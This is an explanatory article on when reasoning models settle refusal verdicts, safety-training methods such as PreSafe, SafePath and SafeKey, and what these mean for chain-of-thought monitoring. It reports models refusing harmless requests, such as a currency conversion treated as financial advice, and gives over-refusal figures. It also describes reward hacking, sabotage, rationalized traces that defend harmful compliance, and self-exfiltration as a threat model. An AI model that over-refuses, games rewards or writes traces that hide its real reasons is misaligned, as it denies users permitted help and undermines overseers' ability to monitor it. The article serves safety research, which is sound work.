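# Early safety verdicts, rationalized reasoning traces and monitoring

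## How a reasoning model comes to refuse, and what a monitor reads

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, makes the model better at mathematics, programming and other problems with many steps. When the model receives a request it should refuse, a person or a program can also read the trace to find out what the model is about to do and why. Some recent training methods push a model to decide whether a request is safe before it writes the trace. An early verdict is a decision to refuse or comply that is fixed before the trace begins or within its first sentences. Whether early verdicts make traces less informative is an open question.

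In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model that anyone can download, which phrases or actions might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm or suicide in other people. The question is borderline because a teacher could have good reason to ask it, but a bully might ask it too.

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each of the model's layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which encode information about the text so far. This stage involves no randomness, so the same prompt always gives the same activations. The model then writes the reasoning trace one token at a time, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next. The model then writes the answer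 in the same way.

Yamaguchi and colleagues had the model write five traces for this question and ten answers after each trace. After two of the traces, all ten answers complied fully, and after the other three, all ten refused. The activations over the prompt were identical in all five runs, so the prompt alone cannot have determined the outcome. It also depended on something in the text that the model happened to write.

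### Choosing at the first word, or later

An ordinary chat model writes no reasoning trace, so its first word already begins either a refusal or an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed how strongly the opening words affect the rest of the reply. Given 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama-2-7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version, which has had no safety training, fulfilled 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training seems to work mostly by changing those first few words.

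The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Papers mostly report it as the attack success rate (ASR), though Qi and colleagues use that name only for tests in which somebody is actively attacking the model. A model that refused everything would score zero, so the rate means little without the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. For example, in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), switching the reasoning trace on changed the verdict for at most 30% of prompts, and in every model tested the changes improved only one of the two rates.

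Refusal could be settled at more points in a reasoning model than in a chat model: when the model finishes reading the prompt, during the trace, or at the transition from trace to answer. The model's first word is also little help in predicting whether it will refuse. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that in a reasoning model's last layers, openings such as "Okay" and "Alright" move towards the top of the predictions while "Sorry" falls, both when the model eventually refuses and when it goes on to write harmful instructions.

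### Two routes from prompt to answer

The prompt can shape the trace, which then shapes the answer, or it can shape the answer directly, in which case the trace is a by-product that doesn't affect the answer. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew these two routes as causal diagrams. They tested for them in models that are now old by changing either the instruction or the trace while holding the other constant.

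When GPT-3.5 Turbo solved school word problems, replacing the numbers in the trace with random ones cut accuracy from 74% to 2%, while a wrong hint in the instruction made no difference. This means the instruction affected the answer through the trace. When the model added long numbers, corrupting the trace lowered accuracy only from 78% to 76%, but a wrong hint in the instruction lowered it to 23%. In three of the six tasks, the instruction affected the answer both directly and through the trace.

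This is what one would expect from the transformer, the architecture nearly all of these models use. When a transformer computes a token of the answer, each layer can draw on activations at every earlier position, including those in the prompt. A verdict the model computed while processing the prompt therefore remains available however long the trace is, and the trace can also influence the answer.

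The direct route has a limit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers, many of them at leading AI companies, explains that information inside the model moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To work on a later layer's result again in the earlier layers, the model has to write it down as a token. Any long enough chain of successive steps must therefore pass through the trace. A refusal may not need a long chain, since chat models can refuse without writing down any reasoning.

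### Looking for the moment of decision

"Decision" here means only a state of the computation from which one outcome is nearly certain. Researchers have several ways of looking for it.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something about a model from its activations. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) built probes to predict whether a reasoning model will call an external software tool, a simpler choice than refusal. They recorded the activations $x$ at one layer just before the first token of the trace, noted whether the model went on to call a tool, and fitted weights $w$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot x)$ gave the probability of a call, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the model called a tool gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case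 in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information that predicts the outcome, but not that the model uses it. The probe may have picked up something other than a decision. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports an example from a medical language model. While the model was still reading, its internal signals showed concern about safety for 11 of the 14 requests it later refused and for none of 20 benign ones. But the same concern appeared for six harmful requests that the model went on to fulfil. Detecting that a request was unsafe was therefore separate from deciding to refuse it, and only the detection was visible during reading.

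Steering goes further than a probe, because it interferes with the computation. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations that came before tool calls ($\mu_+$), averaged those that came before other responses ($\mu_-$), and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations $h$ as it ran:

$$h' = h + \alpha(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards a tool call, and a negative one pushes it away. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model Qwen3-4B reasoned that it had no way to play music and told the user so. The probe had estimated the chance of a tool call at 0.16. With $\alpha$ at 12, the model reviewed the same facts in its trace, concluded that the user must want the volume tool, and set the volume to 100.

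The third method, resampling, needs no access to activations. The researcher stops the model at some point, lets it continue many times from there, and counts the outcomes. The five traces for the self-harm question came from this method. Yamaguchi and colleagues score each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing fulfilment of the request. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.49 across all answers to that question and 0 within any single trace, so all the variation came from differences between traces.

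They chose this question because it has this gap, and it is not typical. Averaged over all their prompts, the standard deviation for GPT-OSS-20B was only 0.045 before they fixed the trace, largely because the model refuses so often. They point out that steady refusals do not prove an early verdict. The model may have decided before the trace, or it may have reached the same refusal by reasoning each time.

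Estimates of when the verdict is settled differ by method. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, probes predicted the verdict only weakly through most of the prompt but much better near its end. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes reasoning models in which the refusal signal persists through the trace, then drops sharply over the last few tokens before the answer.

### Faithful traces and load-bearing traces

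Knowing when a model decided does not show whether its trace describes the decision correctly. A trace is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer. It is load-bearing if changing its content can change the answer. A trace can have one of these properties without the other, though people often confuse them.

Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb. By the end of the prompt, the model is certain to refuse, because the request is for a weapon that could kill people. It then writes in its trace that the user wants bomb-making instructions, that these could get people killed, and that it should refuse. The trace is faithful because it gives the actual reason, but it is not load-bearing, since the model would still refuse if the trace were replaced with a row of dots. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes such a trace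 as an accurate "transcript" of earlier reasoning that determines the answer directly, without relying on the trace.

Researchers call this kind of reasoning post-hoc, and *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls the conclusion reached beforehand a "pre-committed answer". In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) accept that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, but they see no strong reason to expect it to be, since the answer no longer depends on it.

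Rationalization, the bad case, is reasoning that defends a decision already made and cites reasons that did not produce it. The steered "Baby Shark" trace comes close. The experimenters know that the vector they added caused the tool call, but the trace contains only guesses about what the user might have meant. The example is imperfect because they kept adding the vector while the model wrote, so the decision may not have been complete before the first word.

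Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish "faithful" from "load-bearing" reasoning differently. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, they call reasoning faithful only if the conclusion causally depends on it, so the bomb trace would fail their test. They require a trace to include the factors that causally affected the conclusion, but not every computation.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, warn against treating an incomplete reasoning trace as a false one. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, for example that a Stanford professor favored a certain option, and examined the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. At least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint, but the hint still influenced the answer partly through those traces.

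The separation is useful for refusals. A correct transcript helps someone who wants to know why a model refused a request, even if the transcript had no effect on the decision.

### What a trace monitor is for

A trace monitor is a person or program that reads reasoning traces to detect or predict bad behavior. Korbak and colleagues have in mind an automated system that flags suspicious cases so that a developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or take a closer look. Monitorability is how well a monitor can identify or predict a model's behavior from what the monitor can observe, and researchers have since begun to measure it directly.

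Korbak and colleagues begin their case for monitoring with tasks that take many successive steps. For these, a model has to put some of its reasoning into the trace, and by default people can read it. They think it likely that many of the gravest harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, need planning of this length. Models also tend to reason in writing when they don't need to. Some that exploited flaws in their training rewards, or manipulated data to get a result, first wrote things like "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their traces.

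Refusals depend mostly on this second tendency. A chat model decides whether to refuse at its first word, and a reasoning model does not have to write out that decision in its reasoning either. Korbak and colleagues say that when a task does not require written reasoning, a monitor can catch some misbehavior, but a trace that shows none is not strong evidence of safety.

They also call the opportunity fragile, mostly for reasons related to training. Reasoning models learn largely from rewards for correct final answers, so their traces can contain whatever helps produce those answers. Much more training of this kind could make traces drift away from readable English. Rewarding the trace itself, say for being short or inoffensive, could make it a poorer record of how the model reached its answer. Training the model to give certain answers can also change the trace, since many of the same weights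 produce both. Models with new architectures might do their long reasoning in activations, without writing any of it down.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, repeated the warning in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), which counts commercial pressure among the threats. However, Korbak and colleagues say a developer might decide that supervising a model's reasoning was justified if it made the model dramatically better aligned and only slightly less monitorable.

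Methods such as PreSafe, from *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), may involve a trade-off of this sort, since they lower harmful compliance by moving the safety decision ahead of the trace. What a monitor loses depends on whether training an early verdict fixes the decision before the trace begins and, if it does, whether the trace then misrepresents what produced that decision. The bomb example shows that the first can be true without the second.

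## Training methods that put the safety decision before the reasoning

The argument for deciding early is that some models behave much worse when they reason. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, the developers of PreSafe, measured this in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They used three small open models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled from its large reasoning model R1, which means it trained them on R1's outputs. On StrongReject, a set of 313 plainly worded harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter (7B) model fulfilled 70.9% of the requests when it reasoned first and 3.1% when it answered straight away. On WildJailbreak, where the wording disguises the harmful aim, the rates were 79.6% and 24.8%. The 8B and 14B models showed similar gaps.

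Turning off reasoning would sacrifice most of the problem-solving ability these models are built for. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the 7B model solved 50.0% of the problems with reasoning and 19.3% without. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found the same trade-off in *SAFEPATH* when they closed the reasoning block as soon as it opened. Harmful compliance on StrongReject fell from 49.2% to zero, but the AIME score halved.

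Very little reasoning is enough to raise harmful compliance. When Chen and colleagues capped the trace, harmful compliance on WildJailbreak stayed high at every cap from 1,024 tokens down to 32, and dropped sharply only when almost no trace was left. *First Token Matters* reports an even earlier change in DeepSeek's distilled models. A refusal signal in their activations stays close to that of a comparable chat model while they read a harmful prompt, then falls at the first token they write. Forcing the trace to begin with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety", cut harmful compliance from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model.

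Training on harmless data can be enough to cause the problem. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) compared chat models with reasoning models built from them by training on mathematics, science or code. The chat models fulfilled fewer than 5% of the harmful requests in StrongReject, while the reasoning models fulfilled 60% to 95%. In many traces, the model notes that a request is harmful, then assumes without evidence that the user has a legitimate purpose or that the question is hypothetical, and complies. But such arguments appeared in only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so they cannot be the whole explanation. In the model whose activations Yong and Bach examined most closely, training had shifted the activations at the last prompt token towards compliance, before the model wrote any argument.

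The effect of reasoning on safety varies by model. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found that turning reasoning on made three open models comply more with both harmless and harmful requests, but made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more. Training can also restore refusals without an early verdict. Yong and Bach restored refusal rates to above 95% by adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to one model's training, and the model kept its reasoning performance. By contrast, *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that safety training can restore a reasoning model's refusals but leaves it worse at reasoning.

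### How PreSafe trains the verdict

PreSafe starts from a teacher, a model that already refuses harmful requests reliably. The teacher can be the same reasoning model with its reasoning switched off. Chen and colleagues give it a set of queries $x_i$ and record $y_i = 1$ when it refuses and $y_i = 0$ when it complies. They then train a classifier to predict these labels from the query alone. The classifier uses BERT, a small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers $h_\psi(x)$, and adds one layer on top:

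$$J_\psi(x) = \sigma(w^\top h_\psi(x) + b)$$

The weights $w$ and $b$ come from training, and $\sigma$ again maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the output is a probability that the teacher would refuse. The classifier can label thousands of new queries quickly, whereas the teacher would have to write an answer to each one.

These probabilities, written $p'_j$, become targets for the reasoning model. It reads a query $x_j$, and before it writes anything, the method averages its last-layer activations over all the tokens of the prompt into one vector $z_\theta(x_j)$. A temporary linear head $H_\phi$, which is a single layer of weights, turns that vector into the model's own probability of refusal:

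$$p_j = \sigma(H_\phi(z_\theta(x_j)))$$

The verdict loss penalizes the distance between the two probabilities over all $M$ queries:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[p'_j \log p_j + (1-p'_j)\log(1-p_j)\right]$$

Suppose the classifier gives a request a 0.97 chance of refusal. If the head predicts only 0.30 from the model's activations, the request adds about 1.18 to the sum. If the head also predicts 0.97, the request adds about 0.13.

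The head has the same form as a probe. Training a probe leaves the model unchanged, but here training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ along with the head's weights $\phi$, so the model learns to produce activations from which the head can easily decode the verdict.

The rest of the training is ordinary fine-tuning on example responses, with its own loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$. For a harmless query, the example contains a reasoning trace and an answer. For a harmful one, it is an immediate refusal. The full objective adds the two losses:

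$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PreSafe}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5. When training ends, they discard the classifier and the head, so the finished model has no separate component that blocks requests. Any lasting effect must come from the changes to the model's weights, which are largest in the later layers.

### Results and the ablation

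Chen and colleagues trained six models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless queries, most of which GPT-5 had helped to generate. On StrongReject, harmful compliance fell from between 26.0% and 67.0% to between 2.9% and 7.1%. On WildJailbreak it fell from between 51.2% and 64.4% to between 14.0% and 24.8%. (The starting rates are lower than those quoted earlier for the 7B model because a different language model judged the answers.)

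The six trained models refused 7.0% to 13.8% of 500 harmless queries from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The refusal rate rose after training in four models and fell in the other two. Because the queries are general instructions, a rate near one in ten is not small, and we can infer little from it about how the models treat harmless questions that sound dangerous.

The training mostly preserved reasoning ability. The 7B model's score on AIME, a 30-problem mathematics test, fell from 50.0% to 46.0%, a difference of about one problem. Its scores rose slightly on MATH-500, another mathematics test, and by four points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

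In a further test, each of the three DeepSeek models learned from a teacher that was the same model with reasoning off. After training, the models were about as safe as their teachers or safer, even with reasoning on. On WildJailbreak, the trained 14B model fulfilled 1.8% of requests, compared with 14.5% for its teacher. A model can therefore recover most of the caution it shows with reasoning off and still write a reasoning trace.

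Chen and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much that part contributed. They set $\lambda$ to zero for the 7B model, which removes the verdict loss but keeps the examples of immediate refusal.

| 7B model | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuning without the verdict loss | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| Full PreSafe | 5.4% | 18.8% |

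The examples alone produced nearly all of the improvement on plainly worded requests but less than a quarter of it on disguised ones, where the verdict loss produced the rest. This is the best evidence that shaping the activations over the prompt matters, though it comes from a single model. It doesn't show whether the model reaches its verdict while processing the prompt, because activations that make danger easier to recognize could also help a model that decides a little later.

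### Refusals without a trace

PreSafe trains a model to refuse harmful requests without writing a reasoning trace, so there is no trace defending the refusal. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user asks for help with a fraudulent email. The original model begins its trace by considering where to start, while the PreSafe model immediately says it cannot comply and gives a general statement about its safety guidelines.

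If a model refuses without writing a reasoning trace, it cannot rationalize the refusal in one. A monitor loses any evidence the trace might have given of why the model refused, which would be useful when the refusal was a mistake. The monitor does not miss a warning of harmful help, because the model gave no help.

The worry about rationalization applies first to the requests that PreSafe lets through. It still lets through 14.0% to 24.8% of requests on WildJailbreak, and the model may then write a full trace. If the model's activations already favor compliance when the trace begins, the trace could present a dangerous request as harmless. An accurate trace would matter most for monitoring in these cases. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their trained models' traces are faithful, so their results are not evidence for or against this worry.

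When GPT-OSS-20B was given a borderline request, the question about triggering thoughts of self-harm, what it wrote in its trace affected the outcome. If training fixed the verdict at the prompt, the trace would no longer have that effect, even if the model still weighed the teacher against the bully in its trace. We don't know whether PreSafe does this to borderline requests, because the tests used clearly harmful queries and everyday harmless ones.

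### Judgments in the first sentences

Other methods keep a trace and train the model on what to write near its beginning. The crudest is DirectRefusal, which, as *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes it, puts the same fixed trace before every refusal in the training data. The trace therefore gives no information about why the model refused a particular request. The method also makes small models refuse far too often. One with 0.6 billion parameters refused 83.6% of the harmless questions in XSTest. These questions only sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

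SafePath, proposed by Jeung and colleagues, trains a model to begin its trace with "Let's think about safety first" when a prompt is harmful. The training covers only those eight tokens. The sentence raises the topic of safety but gives no verdict, so the model still has to work out whether the request is safe. The model sometimes repeats the sentence later in the trace, on average 1.7 times per StrongReject request and more than eight times per request under one kind of attack. Harmful compliance on StrongReject fell from 37.3% to zero in the 8B model.

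Jeung and colleagues also tried opening sentences that do contain a verdict. They trained one version of the 8B model to begin with a statement that the request is harmful, and another to begin with a statement that it cannot answer for safety reasons. They measured harmful compliance on BeaverTails, another set of harmful prompts.

| Opening sentence | Harmful compliance | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
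|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.2% | 90.4% | 53.3% |
| Think about safety first | 7.7% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| The request is harmful | 2.7% | 47.6% | 30.0% |
| Cannot answer for safety reasons | 2.0% | 75.8% | 36.7% |

The written verdicts made the models safer. They also made them much worse at mathematics, because the models sometimes began their answers to ordinary problems with these sentences and then stopped working on the problems. Asked to convert a currency, one model opened with its refusal sentence and then explained that it must avoid giving financial advice. That explanation looks like rationalization, since the trained opening is much more likely to have caused the refusal than any concern about finance. This is only one example, but it shows that a model can produce a reason to fit a verdict it has already written.

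SafePath's milder sentence can still make models refuse harmless requests. *First Token Matters* retested the method and found that over-refusal on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 74.8% in the 8B DeepSeek model and from 13.2% to 54.8% in the 7B model. It rose only from 1.6% to 9.2% in Qwen3-8B, which refused far more of the plainly harmful requests to begin with.

*R1-Act* (Kim et al., 2025) puts an explicit verdict a little further into the trace. Kim and colleagues observe that reasoning models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as chat models can, yet often fulfil the harmful ones. Simply adding an instruction to judge the request first lowered the 7B DeepSeek model's average harmful compliance from 80.2% to 54.6%. Their training examples make this judgment a fixed step. The model restates the request in one sentence, judges in one sentence whether it is harmful, and only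 then works on an answer. If it judges the request harmful, it writes a stock sentence stating that no further thought is necessary, and the trace ends.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the judgments for these examples. The prompt from In and colleagues asked it for a one-sentence rationale starting with "I think this instruction is", which puts the verdict before the reason. A model trained on such sentences commits to "harmful" before it has written why. The written reason cannot have led to the written verdict, since it comes later, but it may still be the true reason if the model worked it out while reading the prompt.

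In *SafeKey*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) look for the verdict in a similar place but don't dictate its wording. They read 60 responses to harmful requests, 30 from the 8B DeepSeek model and 30 from a version of it with safety training. Every response opened by restating the request. The next sentence, which they call the key sentence, either expressed concern or started on the task, and usually indicated whether the whole response would be safe. They identified such a sentence in 86.7% of the original model's responses and in all of the safety-trained model's responses.

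SafeKey strengthens this sentence in two ways. The first closely resembles PreSafe: temporary linear heads learn to predict from averaged activations whether the request is safe, and the developers discard them after training. One head reads the activations over the prompt and the restatement together, and the other reads only the restatement. The second is query masking, which hides the user's prompt and trains the model to write the key sentence from its own restatement. The full objective is

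$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{heads}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token of the training examples.

Query masking matters for monitoring because it trains the model to base its safety verdict on its reasoning trace. The prompt is hidden during this training, so the verdict can depend only on what the model has written. Zhou and colleagues had reason to think this would help. They collected 148 restatements from cases in which an attack had succeeded against the safety-trained model, and asked the same model to judge the requests from the restatements alone. It judged 80.4% of them correctly, so in most of these cases it had written enough to recognize the danger but had not used it. In normal operation the prompt is visible again, so the verdict can still depend on it directly.

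Across six safety tests, an average of 17.8% of the 7B model's responses were maximally harmful after SafeKey training, compared with 25.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The SafeKey model also answered fewer of XSTest's harmless questions. The score for not refusing them was 94.4 before any safety training, 77.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 70.4 after SafeKey training.

Harmful-compliance rates are useful for comparing methods mainly within a single paper, because papers use different judges and different definitions of a harmful response. On StrongReject, for example, the rate for the untrained 7B DeepSeek model is 37.4% as reported by Zhou and colleagues, 49.2% by Jeung and colleagues, 66.0% by Chen and colleagues in their main results, and 74.4% by In and colleagues.

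### Judgments at the end of the trace

Deliberative alignment instead trains the model to reason its way to a verdict. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes using this method on the company's o-series reasoning models. OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then shows the model the relevant safety rules together with a request, and collects traces in which the model discusses those rules. Next it removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining requests and traces, so that the model learns to recall the rules and apply them unprompted. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using scores from a second model that can see the rules.

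A sample trace from the model o1 shows the intended order. The user has written a request in a simple code. The model decodes it, identifies that the user wants to avoid the police, checks this against the rules, considers whether the instruction to reply in plain text changes anything, and finally decides to refuse. The early steps seem to contribute to the decision, since the model could hardly judge the request before decoding it. With a plainly worded request, the model could decide to refuse first and still write a trace in the same order. The position of a verdict in the text shows when the model wrote it, which may be later than when the model decided.

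Other models can learn this style of reasoning without gaining all of its benefit. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six chat models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on safety reasoning from seven reasoning models, some smaller than the chat models they taught. The students learned to reason about the rules but still gave some unsafe answers, and in those cases their activations stayed closer to the original chat model's. For many of the harmful requests that a student sometimes fulfilled, more than half of eight sampled responses were safe. When the researchers chose the response whose activations least resembled the original model's, harmful compliance fell by about 28% to 35% on average, depending on the test.

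As with the self-harm question, the prompt alone cannot have fixed the verdict when the same student model refuses a request in some samples and fulfils it in others. The discussion of the rules may have made the difference, but a chance choice of opening words could also have done so.

Answer-then-check delays the judgment further. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, train a model to begin its trace with a short summary of the answer it would give, even to a harmful request. The model then checks the summary against a safety policy and either answers or refuses. The user sees only the final response. The method relies on the harm usually being plain in the answer, even when clever wording hides the purpose of the request. The summary also shows a monitor what answer the model was prepared to give.

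The training set contains 80,426 examples, though training on only 500 of them gave comparable results. A separate model wrote the safety analysis for each example, and for harmful queries it was given the relevant policy, the query and the summary. The developers removed examples whose analysis contradicted its own verdict. The student therefore learns from analyses that always agree with their verdicts, but this does not guarantee that its own analyses determine its verdicts. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found that several other methods meant to encourage safety reasoning mostly made models refuse more, without making them deliberate more.

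Cao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. For a harmful query, the reward is

$$r = \lambda_{\text{safety}}\left(R_{\text{safety}}(o_{\text{intended}}) + R_{\text{safety}}(o_{\text{ans}})\right) + \lambda_{\text{format}}R_{\text{format}}(o)$$

where $o_{\text{intended}}$ is the summary, $o_{\text{ans}}$ is the final answer, $o$ is the whole output, and each $R$ is 1 if that part passes its test and 0 if it fails. The first term rewards the model for a summary that is already safe. This improved safety overall, and the summaries became safe too. But a model that drafts only safe summaries has to recognize the danger before it starts the check. The reward thus encourages an early verdict in a method designed to postpone it, and the check that follows may have little left to decide.

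## The argument that an early verdict makes the reasoning a justification

If a model has settled whether to refuse before it starts to reason, the reasoning may do no more than defend that choice. For PreSafe, which trains a verdict into the activations over the prompt, the argument runs like this:

1. The verdict loss makes the activations over the prompt predict whether the model will refuse.
2. When the model computes each later token, it can draw on those activations.
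3. Training rewards traces that agree with the outcome.
4. The trace therefore only has to fit the verdict, and need not contain the reasons that produced it.

What training does to the activations, which traces it rewards, and whether a model uses a verdict stored in the prompt's activations are all empirical questions. The transformer's design guarantees only that later tokens can draw on the prompt. The conclusion that the reasoning is a justification is an inference, and a weaker one than it may appear, because a trace that only has to fit the verdict can still give the true reasons for it.

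### Testing the steps

PreSafe's verdict loss makes the activations match the teacher's verdict, which may differ from the trained model's own behavior. When a trained model still fulfils a disguised harmful request, the activations may have favored compliance, or they may have favored refusal and something later overrode them. To find out, one would have to train a new probe on the finished model's outcomes.

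Models without this training already carry an early signal of the verdict. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* reports AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.95 for probes that predicted the verdict from the activations at the first token of the trace. A classifier given only the token itself did little better than chance. The study also found that safety training does not always strengthen this signal. Training on traces from outside sources, as SafeKey does, lowered the AUROC by about 0.11, while training on a model's own traces left it roughly unchanged. The SafeKey result is surprising because its temporary heads closely resemble PreSafe's. The study did not test PreSafe, so we can't assume that PreSafe's verdict loss has the intended effect.

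Steering gives some evidence that an early signal can shape what a model writes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested small chat models on yes-or-no questions. It computed a "yes" direction from the activations just before the trace, then added it at every token the model wrote. On one sports question, this flipped a correct answer, and the model supported the new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the facts in the trace stayed correct but the answer didn't follow from them. However, the steering continued while the model wrote its answer, so it may have changed the answer directly. It also had little effect on the answers of the one reasoning model tested.

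Whether training rewards reasoning that agrees with the verdict depends on the method. Cao and colleagues removed training examples whose safety analysis contradicted its own verdict, so their model learned only from traces that agree. In PreSafe's training examples, refusals have no trace, so every trace leads to a helpful answer.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Monitoring*, describe reinforcement learning as a search for traces that make a high-reward answer more likely. They think such traces will plausibly stay informative, since models learn from human text and understandable reasoning is probably the most useful kind. But this applies only when the trace helps the model reach a high-reward answer. If the prompt has already settled the verdict, rewarding only the answer gives every trace the same reward, so it favors neither true traces nor ones that match the verdict.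 Pressure to match the verdict would have to come from elsewhere, such as the training examples or a grader that reads the trace. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, apply such pressure directly by rewarding a trace for predicting the output that follows it better than other traces for the same prompt do.

Even so, rewarding a model for outcomes can lead it to argue for those outcomes in its traces. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning to make Llama 3 8B Instruct comply with harmful requests. In other runs, they trained it to prefer, for example, immediate payoffs over delayed ones. They gave the model written principles that conflicted with its training. As training went on, the model followed the principles less often and increasingly twisted them in its traces to support what it did. In one trace, the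 model argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism.

These experiments did not establish when the model decided. In the payoff tests, Howe and Carroll instructed the model to say what it thought was right before it went through the principles, so the verdict came first by design. When they dropped that instruction, the self-serving arguments still usually increased, though less smoothly.

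A model also has a practical reason to write a trace that doesn't affect its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* points out that a model gains little by reworking something it already knows. If it makes a mistake while reasoning, it may do better to keep its original answer. This explains why a trace might not affect the answer, but gives no reason to expect the trace to be false. When someone asks for bomb-making instructions, the true reason for refusing is also the easiest one to write down. False reasons seem more likely when the real cause is one a model would rarely see in its training examples, such as a harmless word that resembles a dangerous one.

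### How much a trace can tell about the outcome

An early verdict limits how much a monitor can learn about the outcome from the trace. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, measure this with conditional mutual information, the amount a trace tells about the outcome beyond what the prompt already tells. If $X$ is the prompt, $Z$ the trace and $Y$ the outcome, here refusal or compliance, then

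$$I(Y;Z\mid X) = H(Y\mid X) - H(Y\mid X,Z)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows only the prompt, and the second is what remains after they have read the trace. If the model refuses a particular prompt with probability $p$, the uncertainty in bits before reading the trace is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

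Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt half the time, and each trace settles the outcome. The uncertainty is 1 bit before anyone reads the trace and zero afterwards, so the trace carries 1 bit about the outcome, the most it can when there are only two possibilities. Now suppose training raises the refusal rate for the same prompt to 98%. The uncertainty before reading is

$$H(0.98) \approx 0.98 \times 0.029 + 0.02 \times 5.644 \approx 0.14$$

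A trace can carry at most 0.14 bits of information about the outcome, however detailed and faithful it is, because it can't remove more uncertainty than there is.

Anwar and colleagues prove that a trace can improve an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is measured in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). For 0.14 bits, this bound is 44 percentage points, but in this example the gain can't exceed 2 points because a monitor that always predicts refusal is already right 98% of the time.

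Those 2 points may be the ones that matter. If the request is harmful, they are the 2% of cases in which the model complies, which a monitor is meant to catch. The 0.14 bits of information in a trace that settles the outcome would be enough to identify all of them.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor knows how often the model refuses each prompt. A real monitor might not recognize an encoded request as dangerous until the model decodes it in the trace. That trace could carry almost no information in the strict sense and still be very helpful to the monitor. A trace can also contain a lot of information about the answer and be useless for monitoring, for example if it reveals the answer's format but not whether the answer is harmful.

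### Why little information does not prove rationalization

Suppose a model always multiplies two long numbers correctly, but only if it writes out the steps. The prompt alone determines the answer, so the trace adds no information about the answer beyond the prompt, even though the model needs the trace to get it right. Similarly, a model that refuses 98% of the time might work through the request in its trace and reach the same conclusion almost every time.

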